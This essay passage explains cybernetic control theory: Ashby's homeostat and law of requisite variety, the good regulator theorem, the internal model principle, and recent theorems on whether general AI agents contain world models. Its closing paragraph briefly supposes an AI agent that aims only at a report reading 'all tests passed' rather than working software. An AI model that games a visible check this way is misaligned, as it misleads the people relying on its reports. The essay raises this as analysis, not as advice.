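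More realistic models are not always more stable, however. When Allesina and Tang arranged predators and prey in patterns that imitate real food webs, stability decreased. In one set of simulations, the largest system with at least an even chance of being stable fell from 482 species to 202. This was still larger than the 72-species limit for purely random interactions.

Cohen and Newman (1988), in *Dynamic Basis of Food Web Organization*, gave a different reply, noting that a community can fail May's condition and still persist, for example by going through a regular cycle. They also called the criteria "erroneous for May's model". That criticism seems too strong for the standard case of independent, normally distributed effects, where *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) connects the condition to Girko's circular law, a theorem about the disc of eigenvalues.

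Thorne drops the randomness and looks for a measure of total deviation that always shrinks. In the simplest version, equal and opposite effects between two species cancel out, however strong they are. The system is stable if the remaining imbalances are together too small to overcome the weakest self-regulation. Size alone therefore does not determine whether a system is stable, and Thorne treats May's result as a description of what typically happens without structure. On that reading, the result applies more directly to a homeostat than to a forest, because Ashby took his connections from a table of random numbers.

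### How far the homeostat adapts

An ordinary feedback loop uses the size and direction of an error to correct it. The homeostat's switches respond only to whether a magnet has passed its limit, and they move to the next position whatever the error's size or direction. They keep no record of which settings failed. Because this blind search needs no information about the cause of the error, it could cope with the glass fibre, but it becomes impractically slow as the number of interacting parts grows. It also fails if no available setting works, a limit that Ashby later generalised in his law of requisite variety.

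The search begins only after something has gone wrong, and each failed setting may make matters worse. A magnet can pass 45° without harm, but an aeroplane near the ground may crash before the search reaches a setting that works. The interval between trials also matters, because a switch that moves too soon abandons a setting that would have worked, while one that moves too late leaves a bad setting in place long enough to do damage.

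Ashby recognised that the method is useless against sudden, lethal changes. He imagined a homeostat with a hidden spring that would drag its magnets away if they reached a particular position, and nothing would steer the machine away from it beforehand. He replied that animals fail in similar circumstances, which is why traps and poisons work, and that a good copy of the brain ought to share its failures. The similarity is weak support for his theory, since anything that learned only from its own mistakes would fail too. People can also learn of a danger from a warning, which the homeostat cannot do.

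In 1960 Ashby claimed more broadly that all isolated determinate systems move towards equilibrium. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* calls this an overstatement, because some chaotic systems move indefinitely through almost all their possible states. The homeostat works even if the claim is false, because its relays keep the switches moving until the magnets settle.

It protects only the variables that Ashby connected to those relays. He described a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain and whose mother had found her leaning against a hot stove, with her flesh burning. An essential variable was in danger, but she had no signal to make her change her behaviour. Changing the signal also changes the goal. Ashby imagined an ultrastable machine that seeks bright light through a red filter and so moves towards red places, but would move towards green ones if the filter were green. Natural selection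 has given animals signals that usually track what they need to survive, but in the homeostat Ashby chose the signal and the limit, and the relays and the switching rule stayed as he had built them.

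## Requisite variety: how much disturbance a regulator can remove

A homeostat searches for ever if none of its switch settings suits its surroundings. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) asked more generally how much disturbance a regulator with a limited number of responses can remove. He measured both disturbances and responses by their variety, the number of distinguishable states or actions. His answer, the law of requisite variety, can be proved by counting alone.

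### Nine disturbances and three responses

Ashby introduced the law as a game between two players, D for disturbance and R for regulator. D chooses a row of a table, and R picks a column after seeing D's choice. The outcome is the letter where the row and column cross. In the simplest version, R's target is the letter *a*.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

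R can always get *a* by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. R could also force *b* or *c* every time. But R needs all three columns, because *a* is in a different column in each row.

Now suppose there are nine disturbances and only three responses. Without heating, the weather would leave a room 0 to 8 degrees below its setting, in whole degrees, and the heater can add 0, 3 or 6 degrees. The heater responds to an outdoor sensor instead of a thermostat, so it acts before the room cools. The table shows how far the room ends up from its setting, with the best response to each kind of weather in bold.

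| Cooling by the weather | Heater adds 0 | Heater adds 3 | Heater adds 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | +3 | +6 |
| 1 | **−1** | +2 | +5 |
| 2 | **−2** | +1 | +4 |
| 3 | −3 | **0** | +3 |
| 4 | −4 | **−1** | +2 |
| 5 | −5 | **−2** | +1 |
| 6 | −6 | −3 | **0** |
| 7 | −7 | −4 | **−1** |
| 8 | −8 | −5 | **−2** |

The heater has reduced nine possible temperatures to three, and no other rule for choosing among its settings could leave fewer. The proof requires only that no outcome appear twice in the same column. This holds for the room because, with the heater at a fixed setting, different amounts of cooling leave different temperatures. Each outcome can therefore appear at most once in each of the three columns, so it can be the result for at most three rows. Nine rows then need at least three outcomes. In general, a table with r rows and c columns needs at least r/c outcomes.

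This is only a minimum, because a regulator can have enough responses but not the right ones. Ashby's table of nine rows and three columns meets the condition, but no two of rows 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9 share a letter, so at least five outcomes remain whatever R chooses.

Ashby usually measured variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. Nine disturbances amount to 3.170 bits and three responses to 1.585, so at least 1.585 bits of variety, or three outcomes, must remain. He wrote that only "variety can destroy variety". He pointed out that the law does not depend on experiment, since it concerns how letters can be arranged in a table, and that no new device could overturn it. People can still misapply it by miscounting the disturbances, responses or outcomes in a real case.

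### From counting to information

A heater whose three settings were selected at random would have the same variety as the one in the table, but it would not regulate the temperature. We need to measure how well each heater's responses match the disturbances to tell the two apart.

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. If a disturbance D takes its values with probabilities p, then H(D) = −Σ p log₂ p. For nine equally likely values, this is log₂ 9, or about 3.170 bits. H(D|R) is the average uncertainty about the disturbance that remains for someone who knows only the response R. The mutual information, I(D;R) = H(D) − H(D|R), is how much knowing the response reduces uncertainty about the disturbance on average.

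The law in this form takes three steps, with E as the outcome:

1. Under any fixed response, different disturbances give different outcomes. Someone who knows the response is therefore at least as uncertain about the outcome as about the disturbance, so H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R).
2. Learning the response cannot, on average, make anyone less certain of the outcome, so H(E) ≥ H(E|R).
3. Together these give H(E) ≥ H(D|R), which is the same as

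H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R).

The uncertainty in the outcome is at least the uncertainty in the disturbance minus the information the response carries about the disturbance. In the heated room, knowing the heater's setting narrows the possible weather conditions from nine to three. The setting therefore carries 1.585 bits of information about the weather and leaves 1.585 bits of uncertainty about it. If a die roll determined the setting, the setting would carry no information about the weather, and the room's temperature would be at least as uncertain as the weather.

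Ashby derived an equivalent inequality, although one line of his printed proof ends with the wrong term. He concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. That capacity can be limited by how much the regulator senses or by how much it can do in response. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers can bring in 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the total. Better intelligence would not be enough, because the general can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day.

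In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (reprinted in 1991), Ashby recalled that he noticed only afterwards how close the law was to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon had shown that a correction channel can remove no more noise from a message than the amount of information the channel carries. A regulator likewise removes noise from a "message" that should never change, such as a steady temperature.

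### How much feedback can achieve

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared controllers that act blindly (open-loop control) with controllers that first measure the system (closed-loop control). They proved that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

Here X is the state of the system before the controller acts, and C is the controller's choice of action. The two ΔH terms are the amounts of entropy that closed-loop and open-loop control can remove. Each bit of information the controller has about the system therefore lets it remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what the best blind action would remove.

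Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. Without a sensor, the controller can't remove any of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the switch's position. With a perfect sensor, it can remove the whole bit by flipping the switch only when the sensor reads "on", so that the switch always ends up off. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, its reading carries 0.531 bits of information about the switch, and the controller can remove that much uncertainty. A controller that could also force the switch off would remove the whole bit without a sensor.

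Ashby's condition that no outcome repeats within a column means that a fixed response removes no variety, so the open-loop term is zero and the new bound reduces to Ashby's law. Touchette and Lloyd later specified in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* that this term must be the most a fixed action could remove from *any* starting distribution, because a measurement changes the distribution the action works on.

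The bound is much more useful for a single action than for a long series. According to *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019), the version for many steps is "very weak" because it guarantees only that some strategy obeys it. Other strategies may break it by using earlier measurements, which the formula leaves out. Control can also be poor when entropy is low, since the temperature of a room that is always at 5 °C has zero entropy. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to cost functions other than entropy.

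### A system whose error quadruples

In Ashby's game all the variety comes from outside. An unstable system also enlarges whatever uncertainty the regulator leaves behind, so the regulator needs a continuing supply of information to keep up. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum. For a linear system with eigenvalues λ, the rate R in bits per step must satisfy

R > Σ log₂|λ|,

where the sum covers only the eigenvalues larger than 1 in size, those of the combinations of deviations that grow if nothing opposes them. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) notes that several groups proved versions of this under different assumptions.

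Suppose an error quadruples at every step, but a controller can first subtract an amount from it, based only on a message from a sensor. The error starts somewhere in a range 8 units wide. A 2-bit message can identify which quarter of the range contains the error, which leaves a range of 2 units. Subtraction can move that range to the centre but can't narrow it, and the quadrupling stretches it back to 8 units.

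| Message at each step | Range at start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 2 bits | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 bits | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

With exactly 2 bits, the controller only keeps the range from growing. If disturbances push the error by up to half a unit either way, they add 1 unit to the range at each step. The range then grows without limit, to 9, 10, 11 and beyond, so the controller needs more than 2 bits per step.

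A fifth possible message is enough, because the range then shrinks to a fifth before it quadruples. With the same disturbances, it settles at 5 units. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that five is the minimum here, even if the disturbances have no fixed maximum size. Their controller regularly checks whether a rare large disturbance has carried the error out of range, and if so it searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the error again. Five messages amount to 2.32 bits, but if the number of messages may vary from step to step, the average can come as close to 2 bits as the designer likes.

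The theorem assumes a perfect sensor and an error-free link. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, proved that the same minimum applies to the information in the sensor's measurements, though meeting it is not always enough. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that for many noisy links, the probability of a large error falls at best as a power of its size, so extreme errors are much more likely than under a bell curve.

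One can calculate a similar growth rate for nonlinear systems, but according to *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026), it is not automatically the minimum data rate. For example, a machine may follow the wrong path quite predictably after a fault.

### Responding to the cause or to the error

The heater with the outdoor sensor responds to the weather, whereas an ordinary thermostat responds only after the room has cooled. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, called the first cause-controlled regulation and the second error-controlled regulation. They illustrated the difference with a cow. A centre in its brain increases heat production when the blood cools, but this response is normally only a reserve. If ice-cold air blows past the animal, a thermometer in its brain shows the temperature rising without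 falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold.

Conant and Ashby argued that error-controlled regulation can never be perfect. Suppose that in the game table R can't see which row D has chosen and can respond only to the outcome. If two disturbances led to the same outcome, R would give both the same response. The same outcome would then appear twice in one column, which the condition rules out. Each disturbance therefore leads to a different outcome, and R removes no variety. Ashby also argued that the regulator gets information about the disturbance only through the outcome, so the steadier it holds the outcome, the less information it can get.

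Thermostats still work, because the size of an error matters as well as the number of possible errors. The proportional loop with a gain of 4 still leaves a different error for each disturbance, but each error is a fifth of what it would be without control. Ashby recognised that when a variable can deviate a little without harm, a regulator can use the information in small errors to prevent large ones.

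Integral control seems to contradict the argument, since it brings the error to zero while a window stays open. Conant (1969), in *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes*, offered the explanation that error-controlled regulators take advantage of constraints in the sequence of disturbances. A steady draught is very predictable, so errors in the first few minutes indicate how much heat the room will need later. Those early errors still occur. If the draught changed at random from minute to minute, a running total of past errors would help little with the next one.

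Conant and Ashby called error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior". That is fair if the regulator can sense every cause in time and respond correctly, as their comparison allows. But an outdoor sensor won't detect visitors warming the room, and a regulator that never measures the room's temperature won't correct for a heater that is weaker than its designer believed. An error-controlled loop responds to the result whatever caused it, so the cow has good reason to keep error control in reserve.

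### Which differences count

Under Ashby's law, differences between disturbances matter only when they call for different responses. The law therefore doesn't imply that a regulator must be as complex as whatever it regulates. Popular accounts often make that claim, and some arguments that people cannot control advanced AI start from it.

In Ashby's example, a press photographer whose twenty subjects all differ in the exposure or distance they require needs a camera with at least twenty settings. Two people standing in the same light at the same distance need only one setting, however different they are in other ways. Ashby also describes a butler who knows that one of three guests is coming to dinner. Mr A drinks sherry or wine, Mrs B drinks gin or brandy, and Mr C drinks red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits either man and gin suits Mrs B,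 so two drinks are enough for all three guests. None of them drinks whisky, so it adds variety to the cellar without helping the butler serve any of them.

In these cases one response suits several disturbances, so the good outcome repeats within a column. Ashby extended the law to allow for this. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls from r/c to r/(kc).

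Ashby also argued that large systems are hard to regulate mainly because they tend to have more disturbances that vary independently, not because of size in itself. When disturbances vary together, the regulator has fewer combinations to handle. Ten windows that people open separately can be open or shut in 1,024 combinations, but if a caretaker always opens and shuts them together, there are only two. Ashby thought that when a regulator's capacity is fixed, regulation may be possible only if such a constraint can be found.

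The required variety also depends on the goal. The heater needs nine settings to hold the room exactly at its target temperature in all nine kinds of weather, but only three if the occupants don't mind being up to 2 degrees too cold. Ashby included lowering one's standards as a solution, though he called it "somewhat trivial".

A barrier can also block some of the disturbance. If insulation kept the weather from cooling the room by more than 2 degrees, those same occupants would need no heater. Ashby compared a tortoise, whose shell reduces all sorts of blows to almost nothing, with an unarmoured fencer, who has to parry each thrust. The fencer needs far more information about the opponent than the tortoise does.

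Several regulators can also share the task. Ten separate rooms, each of which may need heating or not, present 1,024 combinations. One central controller would need a different response to each combination, but ten thermostats with two responses each can manage them all. As a group, the thermostats still satisfy the law, because their combined variety is 1,024. This works less well if the rooms exchange heat, since one thermostat's action then disturbs the neighbouring rooms.

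Ashby could be careless about what counted as part of the regulator. He wrote that under the law of requisite variety, Hitler's control over Germany, often described as total, amounted to "just 1 man-power", although he added that this still needed testing. The claim may hold for the decisions Hitler made personally, but a dictator also rules through officials and police who choose their own responses. If we count them as part of the regulator, its capacity is much greater.

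A regulator is still bound by the law of requisite variety. If disturbances need different responses, and nobody can block them or share the work, a regulator with too few responses will let some through. Ashby advised ecologists, economists and psychotherapists to accept that limit and decide which disturbances mattered most.

### Stafford Beer on management

The British management theorist Stafford Beer, whom *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* lists among the people Ashby influenced, based a theory of organisations on the law. In books such as *Brain of the Firm* (1972) and *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), Beer started from the fact that a manager can distinguish far fewer situations than a company or its market can produce. To make up the difference, an organisation has to reduce the variety that reaches the manager, for instance through summaries and reports of exceptions, or amplify the manager's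 own variety by training staff and delegating decisions to them. Beer called these methods attenuation and amplification.

When local staff handle the common disturbances, head office needs much less information. Suppose a company has 100 shops, and each shop is in one of eight conditions every day. The staff can handle seven of these, which are equally common. The eighth needs help from head office and occurs at each shop one day in a hundred. If the shops vary independently, a full report from all of them carries about 286 bits a day on average, while a report that lists only the shops in the eighth condition carries about 8. The other 278 bits describe which of the seven conditions the remaining shops are in, and head office doesn't need them because the staff handle those conditions themselves.

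Amplification doesn't let a manager escape Ashby's law, because the extra variety comes from staff who observe their own shops and choose their own responses. A manager who delegated nothing could not get it by issuing firmer orders. Attenuation is risky because somebody has to decide in advance which differences matter. If a faulty delivery causes a small loss in all 100 shops, each shop may treat the loss as routine and not report it to head office. Beer warned that ignorance also reduces variety, since managers don't respond to problems they have never heard of.

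## Whether a good regulator must be a model of its environment

A heater with an outdoor sensor needs a rule that assigns a setting to each kind of weather. In the 1970 paper that compared cause-controlled with error-controlled regulation, Conant and Ashby also argued that the best rule of this kind makes the regulator a model of the system it regulates. They wrote that engineers had treated model-making as optional and that their theorem made it compulsory. They added that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently for survival must learn by forming models of its environment. Their proof supports much less than that. Later theorems come closer, but "model" has different senses in them, and they hold under different conditions.

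### The theorem and its proof

The system is in a state S, and each state has a fixed probability. The regulator makes a response R, which may depend on S and may also involve chance. Together, S and R determine an outcome Z. Conant and Ashby called a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), as low as possible. They proved that for the simplest optimal regulator,

R = h(S),

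where h is a function. Such a regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. This is the whole of what "model" means in the theorem.

Suppose the weather is equally likely to be sunny, mild or cold, and a heater can be off, low or full. The table shows what happens to the room.

| Weather | Heater off | Heater low | Heater full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | comfortable | hot | hot |
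| Mild | comfortable | comfortable | hot |
| Cold | cold | comfortable | hot |

If a regulator leaves the heater off in sunny and mild weather, and tosses a coin to choose between off and low in cold weather, the room is comfortable with probability 5/6 and cold with probability 1/6, so the entropy is 0.65 bits. Choosing low more often in cold weather makes the more common outcome, a comfortable room, even more common, which lowers the entropy. If the regulator always chooses low in cold weather, the room is always comfortable and the entropy is zero.

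The general proof uses the same step. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes produced two different outcomes from the same state. By changing how often it makes each response, it could shift probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one. This always lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome from each state.

The regulator may still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, as off and low do in mild weather. Conant and Ashby regarded this as unnecessary complexity. If the regulator settles on a single response for each such case, the outcomes stay the same and R becomes a function of S.

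### How far the title outruns the proof

The "every" in the title *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* is too strong, as Conant and Ashby conceded in their comments on the theorem. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose its action in mild weather keeps the room just as comfortable without meeting the definition of a model.

The theorem's use of "good" is also a problem. A regulator that always runs the heater at full makes the room hot in all weather. The entropy of the outcome is zero and the regulator does not act at random, so by the theorem's standard it is as good as one that keeps the room comfortable. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350 °F (about 177 °C). Conant and Ashby began with a definition of regulation based on a set of good outcomes, but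 said openly that they would use entropy instead. This defect is easy to fix. If a comfortable room scores 1, any other room scores 0, and a good regulator must achieve the highest average score, the one that always runs the heater at full no longer qualifies.

That change does not justify the word "model", because h may be a constant function. If insulation kept the room comfortable in all weather with the heater off, the best regulator would be a heater that never came on, and its setting would carry no information about the weather. Even the regulator that keeps the uninsulated room comfortable has the same setting in sunny and mild weather, and it could not be used to predict tomorrow's weather. The proof also assumes that the regulator can respond to S directly, so the regulator never has to work out the state from incomplete evidence.

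The mathematician John Baez wrote a blog post in 2016 largely to work out what the paper meant. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, credit Baez and the researcher John Wentworth with noticing that the theorem covers only some good regulators. *A Straightforward Explanation* recommends treating the theorem as a neat result about random variables and entropy that has little to do with models. That seems right. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) calls the original paper's spirit inspirational, but finds the theorem of little immediate use for neural networks because its premises are so unlikely to hold in practice. For example, the theorem applies only to regulators that reach the exact minimum of entropy, which trained networks rarely do.

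### What a limited memory has to keep

Wentworth proposed a repair in 2021 in which the regulator maximizes its expected score instead of minimizing entropy. The repair also drops the assumption that the regulator can see the system's state. Most importantly, the regulator has to store what it has learned before it knows what it will use the information for.

Suppose a caretaker reads a weather forecast in the afternoon and leaves a note for a colleague on the night shift. The colleague learns which job needs doing only after dark, and has only the note to rely on. There are four possible forecasts. Two, from different weather stations, put the chance of frost at 80 per cent. The other two put it at 60 and 30 per cent.

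If the only possible job is heating the pipes, which is worthwhile when the chance of frost is above 50 per cent, the caretaker need only write "yes" or "no". If the job may instead be covering the seedlings, which is worthwhile above 70 per cent, forecasts of 60 and 80 per cent require different notes, so the caretaker needs three notes, one for each chance of frost. In either case, the caretaker doesn't have to record which station issued the forecast.

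In Wentworth's version, X is the early data, M is what the regulator stores, and Y is later information that determines the task. The tasks must be varied enough that whenever two values of X imply different probabilities for the system's state, at least one task has a different best response for each value. If M stores only the information needed for optimal performance, it corresponds one-to-one with the probability distribution over states given X.

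The proof has two parts. If two values of X imply the same probabilities, every task has the same best response for both, so storing the difference would waste memory. If they imply different probabilities, some task requires different responses, and the regulator can give them only if it has stored something different for each value.

This is much closer to what people usually mean by a model, since the memory stands in for a state the regulator can no longer observe. It also gives a reason to expect that a neural network trained on many tasks will retain information about the world that produced its training data. However, the proof assumes optimal performance and a memory with no spare capacity. A large network makes mistakes and has room to memorise irrelevant details, such as the name of the weather station. With less varied tasks, even an optimal memory could merge states that differ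 in important ways. The result also does not require the memory to hold any information about how the state will change.

### Controllers that reproduce the disturbance

Control engineers meanwhile developed a separate result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham set out in 1976. It concerns how a disturbance changes over time. The simplest example is integral control, in which a running total of errors cancels a steady draught. The draught follows the rule d(t+1) = d(t), and the running total follows the same rule once the error is zero.

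A changing disturbance needs a different controller. Suppose the weather alternately warms the room by 5 degrees and cools it by 5, so that d(t+1) = −d(t). An integral controller that adds half of each error to its output always responds one step late. The error settles into swings of about 6.7 degrees, which is worse than having no controller at all. Let u be the amount the controller removes and x = d − u the error that remains, and give the controller the rule

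u(t+1) = −u(t) − x(t)/2.

If the controller starts from zero, the error goes from 5 to −2.5, 1.25, −0.625 and so on, halving in size at each step. Once the error is almost zero, the rule reduces to u(t+1) = −u(t), and the controller alternates by itself in step with the weather.

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, proves a general version for systems that change in steps according to fixed rules. It has four conditions:

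- Wherever the whole system starts, it ends up in a set of states in which its behaviour follows that of the outside world.
- Regulation in those states is perfect.
- The controller works by error feedback, so nothing outside it affects how it changes while the error is zero.
- The sequence of controller states is enough to tell any two states of the outside world apart.

Under these conditions, each state of the outside world has its own controller state, and the controller states change in the same pattern as the states they represent. Whether the last condition holds depends partly on how one describes the system. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanation for non-specialists, points out that two outside states can count as one if the difference between them never affects the controller.

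Wonham also argues that regulation needs error feedback to stay perfect when the equipment or the outside world varies slightly. This gives a formal reason to doubt Conant and Ashby's low opinion of error control.

Perfect regulation is a demanding condition, though. A proportional thermostat can remove most of a disturbance without reproducing it. The principle also requires the controller to copy only the signals it must cancel or follow, which may be a very small part of its surroundings. Wonham says the result captures only a "primitive" intelligence, and he leaves open questions about learning and adaptation. An AI agent that performs many different tasks, none of them perfectly, does not meet the principle's conditions, so the principle does not establish whether the agent contains a model.

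### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent internal model. Virgo and colleagues proved a theorem that covers these agents too, by changing what it means to have a model.

Virgo and colleagues describe an agent and its environment as two coupled machines. The agent's internal state determines its action. The action and the environment's current state determine the environment's next state and a sensor reading, which changes the agent's internal state. An observer chooses a "good set" of pairs of agent and environment states that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty subset that is forward-closed, which means that every pair in the subset leads to a pair in the same subset. They call this subset a regulating set. A system that starts in it will never leave the good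 set.

A simple thermostat illustrates the definition. The room warms by one degree at each step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off when the sensor reads 21 °C or more, switches it on at 19 °C or less, and otherwise leaves it alone. The good set contains every pair with a temperature from 19 to 21 °C.

| Heater | Temperature | Next temperature | Heater after the reading |
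|---|---|---|---|
| on | 19 | 20 | on |
| on | 20 | 21 | off |
| off | 21 | 20 | off |
| off | 20 | 19 | on |

Each row leads to another row, so these four pairs form a regulating set. The good set contains two more pairs, but they do not belong in the regulating set because the room would reach 22 °C with the heater on at 21 °C, and would fall to 18 °C with the heater off at 19 °C.

An observer can now attribute a "belief" to each state of the thermostat by listing the temperatures that occur with it in the regulating set. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and when it is off, at 20 or 21 °C. These beliefs change sensibly. Someone who knew that the room was at 19 or 20 °C and then heated it for one step would expect 20 or 21 °C, and a reading of 21 °C would rule out 20 °C. The thermostat switches off after that reading, and the belief attached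 to "off" includes 21 °C. That belief also includes 20 °C, so it is less precise than the evidence allows, but Virgo and colleagues let an agent forget information as long as it never excludes a real possibility.

They proved that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it consistent beliefs of this kind, with its environment as the model, that always place the environment in an acceptable state. The proof is short because the two descriptions contain the same information. The beliefs update consistently if the set of pairs is forward-closed, and they place the environment in acceptable states if the set lies inside the good set. The theorem applies both to a thermostat regulating a room and to an animal regulating its own body temperature, though in both cases the model is of the environment. The construction resembles some versions of the free energy principle,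 a theory of how organisms persist, but Virgo and colleagues do not know whether there is an exact connection.

Because the theorem is this general, some of the models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its attributed belief never changes, even when the people and doors around it move in complicated ways. At the other extreme, each clue changes a detective's state in a way that reflects the case. The theorem covers both but gives no measure of the difference between them. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that anyone designing a regulator should start by building a model.

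The beliefs also depend on the observer's choices of where the agent ends, what counts as success and which regulating set to use. Virgo and colleagues maintain that the interpretation is not arbitrary, since the patterns that make it possible really exist in the system's behaviour. However, the theorem adds little evidence about what happens inside an AI agent, because we can describe an agent as having beliefs about its environment just by knowing that it reliably keeps some quantity within limits. The proof also covers only deterministic systems, and Virgo and colleagues say that it is not obvious how to extend it to systems that involve chance.

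### World models in AI agents

AI researchers use "world model" for several kinds of system. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) applies the term to models that predict how an environment changes, simulators learned from data, and programs that generate video. It adds that a world model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose.

*A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) connects this work directly to Conant and Ashby. It proposes that an AI system could use a compressed representation whose states match those of its environment one-to-one, while a further internal model monitors how well the regulator is doing. It also describes cases that would strain such a scheme. In one, disturbances build up and arrive in bursts of very different sizes, like avalanches on a sandpile, and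 the regulator recovers only if it has enough time between bursts.

This is a suggestion about design, and Conant and Ashby's theorem gives it little support. The theorem does not require a one-to-one match, so the heater can satisfy it while treating sunny and mild weather alike. Alicea and colleagues also take the law of requisite variety to mean that regulator and system should have similar variety, but the law only sets a minimum for the regulator. Their article appeared in a Royal Society journal in May 2026 with a more cautious abstract, which JOPRO's *Royal Society Philosophical Transactions A* (2026) reproduces. In the preprint they had promised a better definition of intelligence, but in the final abstract they describe the theorem as a "potential approach" to developing world models.

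Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a much more specific result in *General agents contain world models*. They showed that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, anyone who can observe its choices can use them to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. They call a set of these estimates a world model.

The environment must have a finite number of states, all of them visible to the agent, and the probabilities must not change over time. Every state must also be reachable from every other. The goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. An agent qualifies if, for every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate.

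The method is to offer the agent a choice of goals and see which one it pursues. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, uses goals simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens on 30 per cent of pushes and then swings shut. We ask the robot either to have the door open on the next push or to have it stay shut for three pushes in a row, and to signal its choice with its first action. The second option succeeds with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, against 0.3 for the first, so an optimal robot chooses the second. If we ask for four pushes, the probability falls to 0.240 and the robot switches to the first option. Somebody who knew nothing about the door could conclude from these two choices that it opens on between 27.6 and 31.8 per cent of pushes.

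Richens and colleagues used a larger family of goals, in which the agent chooses between an event happening at most k times in a series of attempts and its happening more than k times. The value of k at which the agent changes its choice reveals the probability. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07. For goals a hundred times longer, it is at most about 0.007. An agent that succeeds at longer goals must therefore have more accurate information about its environment.

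The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If an action has a one in a thousand chance of causing an accident, the same formula with n = 101 allows an error of nearly five in a thousand, so an agent could meet the standard while ignoring the accident. Anyone using a recovered model to check an agent's plans for safety would need to account for this, because rare accidents may be what they most want to predict.

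Richens and colleagues also proved that agents that pursue only immediate results need no world model in this sense. Such an agent's choice between two actions may reveal which is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. An ordinary thermostat is even simpler, since it has only one goal. The theorem applies to agents that can do many different things over many steps, so it does not establish Conant and Ashby's claim about regulators in general.

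In their experiments, Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random movement through a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, giving some agents more data than others. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their errors shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became able to handle longer goals. This is encouraging because real agents tend to have similar gaps. However, the environment was tiny, and the result doesn't show that the method would work on the open internet or in a large software project.

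The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Their theorem does show that no agent can achieve the required performance without acquiring the information, but an enormous table listing the correct action for every goal and every history would also satisfy it, without containing anything that worked like a simulation. Richens and colleagues accept that they have shown only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Brooks's view could therefore be right despite the theorem, though it is hard to believe that anyone could store such a table for a complex environment.

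The recovered model may also lack causal information. An agent could predict both a room's temperature and a thermometer's reading without having learned which one affects the other, which it would need to know if somebody held a candle under the thermometer. Richens and colleagues cite earlier work showing that agents need a causal model to adapt to changes in their environment, and infer that adapting takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

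Cifuentes removed two of the original conditions by allowing agents to act at random and to see only part of their environment. Randomness makes the bound looser. The failure rate must also now be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two options would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the environment.

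In the proof for partly hidden environments, the goals have no deadline, so an agent can achieve them as well as possible by wandering at random until it happens to reach the right state. Only its first action, which commits it to one of the two options, has to reflect any knowledge of the environment. The agent may not be able to tell that it has succeeded. Cifuentes warns that the theorem might fail if agents also had to achieve their goals quickly.

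The proof also requires goals that refer to the actual state of the environment. Cifuentes notes that an agent whose goals refer only to what it observes may need no knowledge of that state. This matters for AI agents because people often judge their work by a visible signal. An agent whose task is to obtain a report that reads "all tests passed" may need to know less about the software than one whose task is to make the software work.

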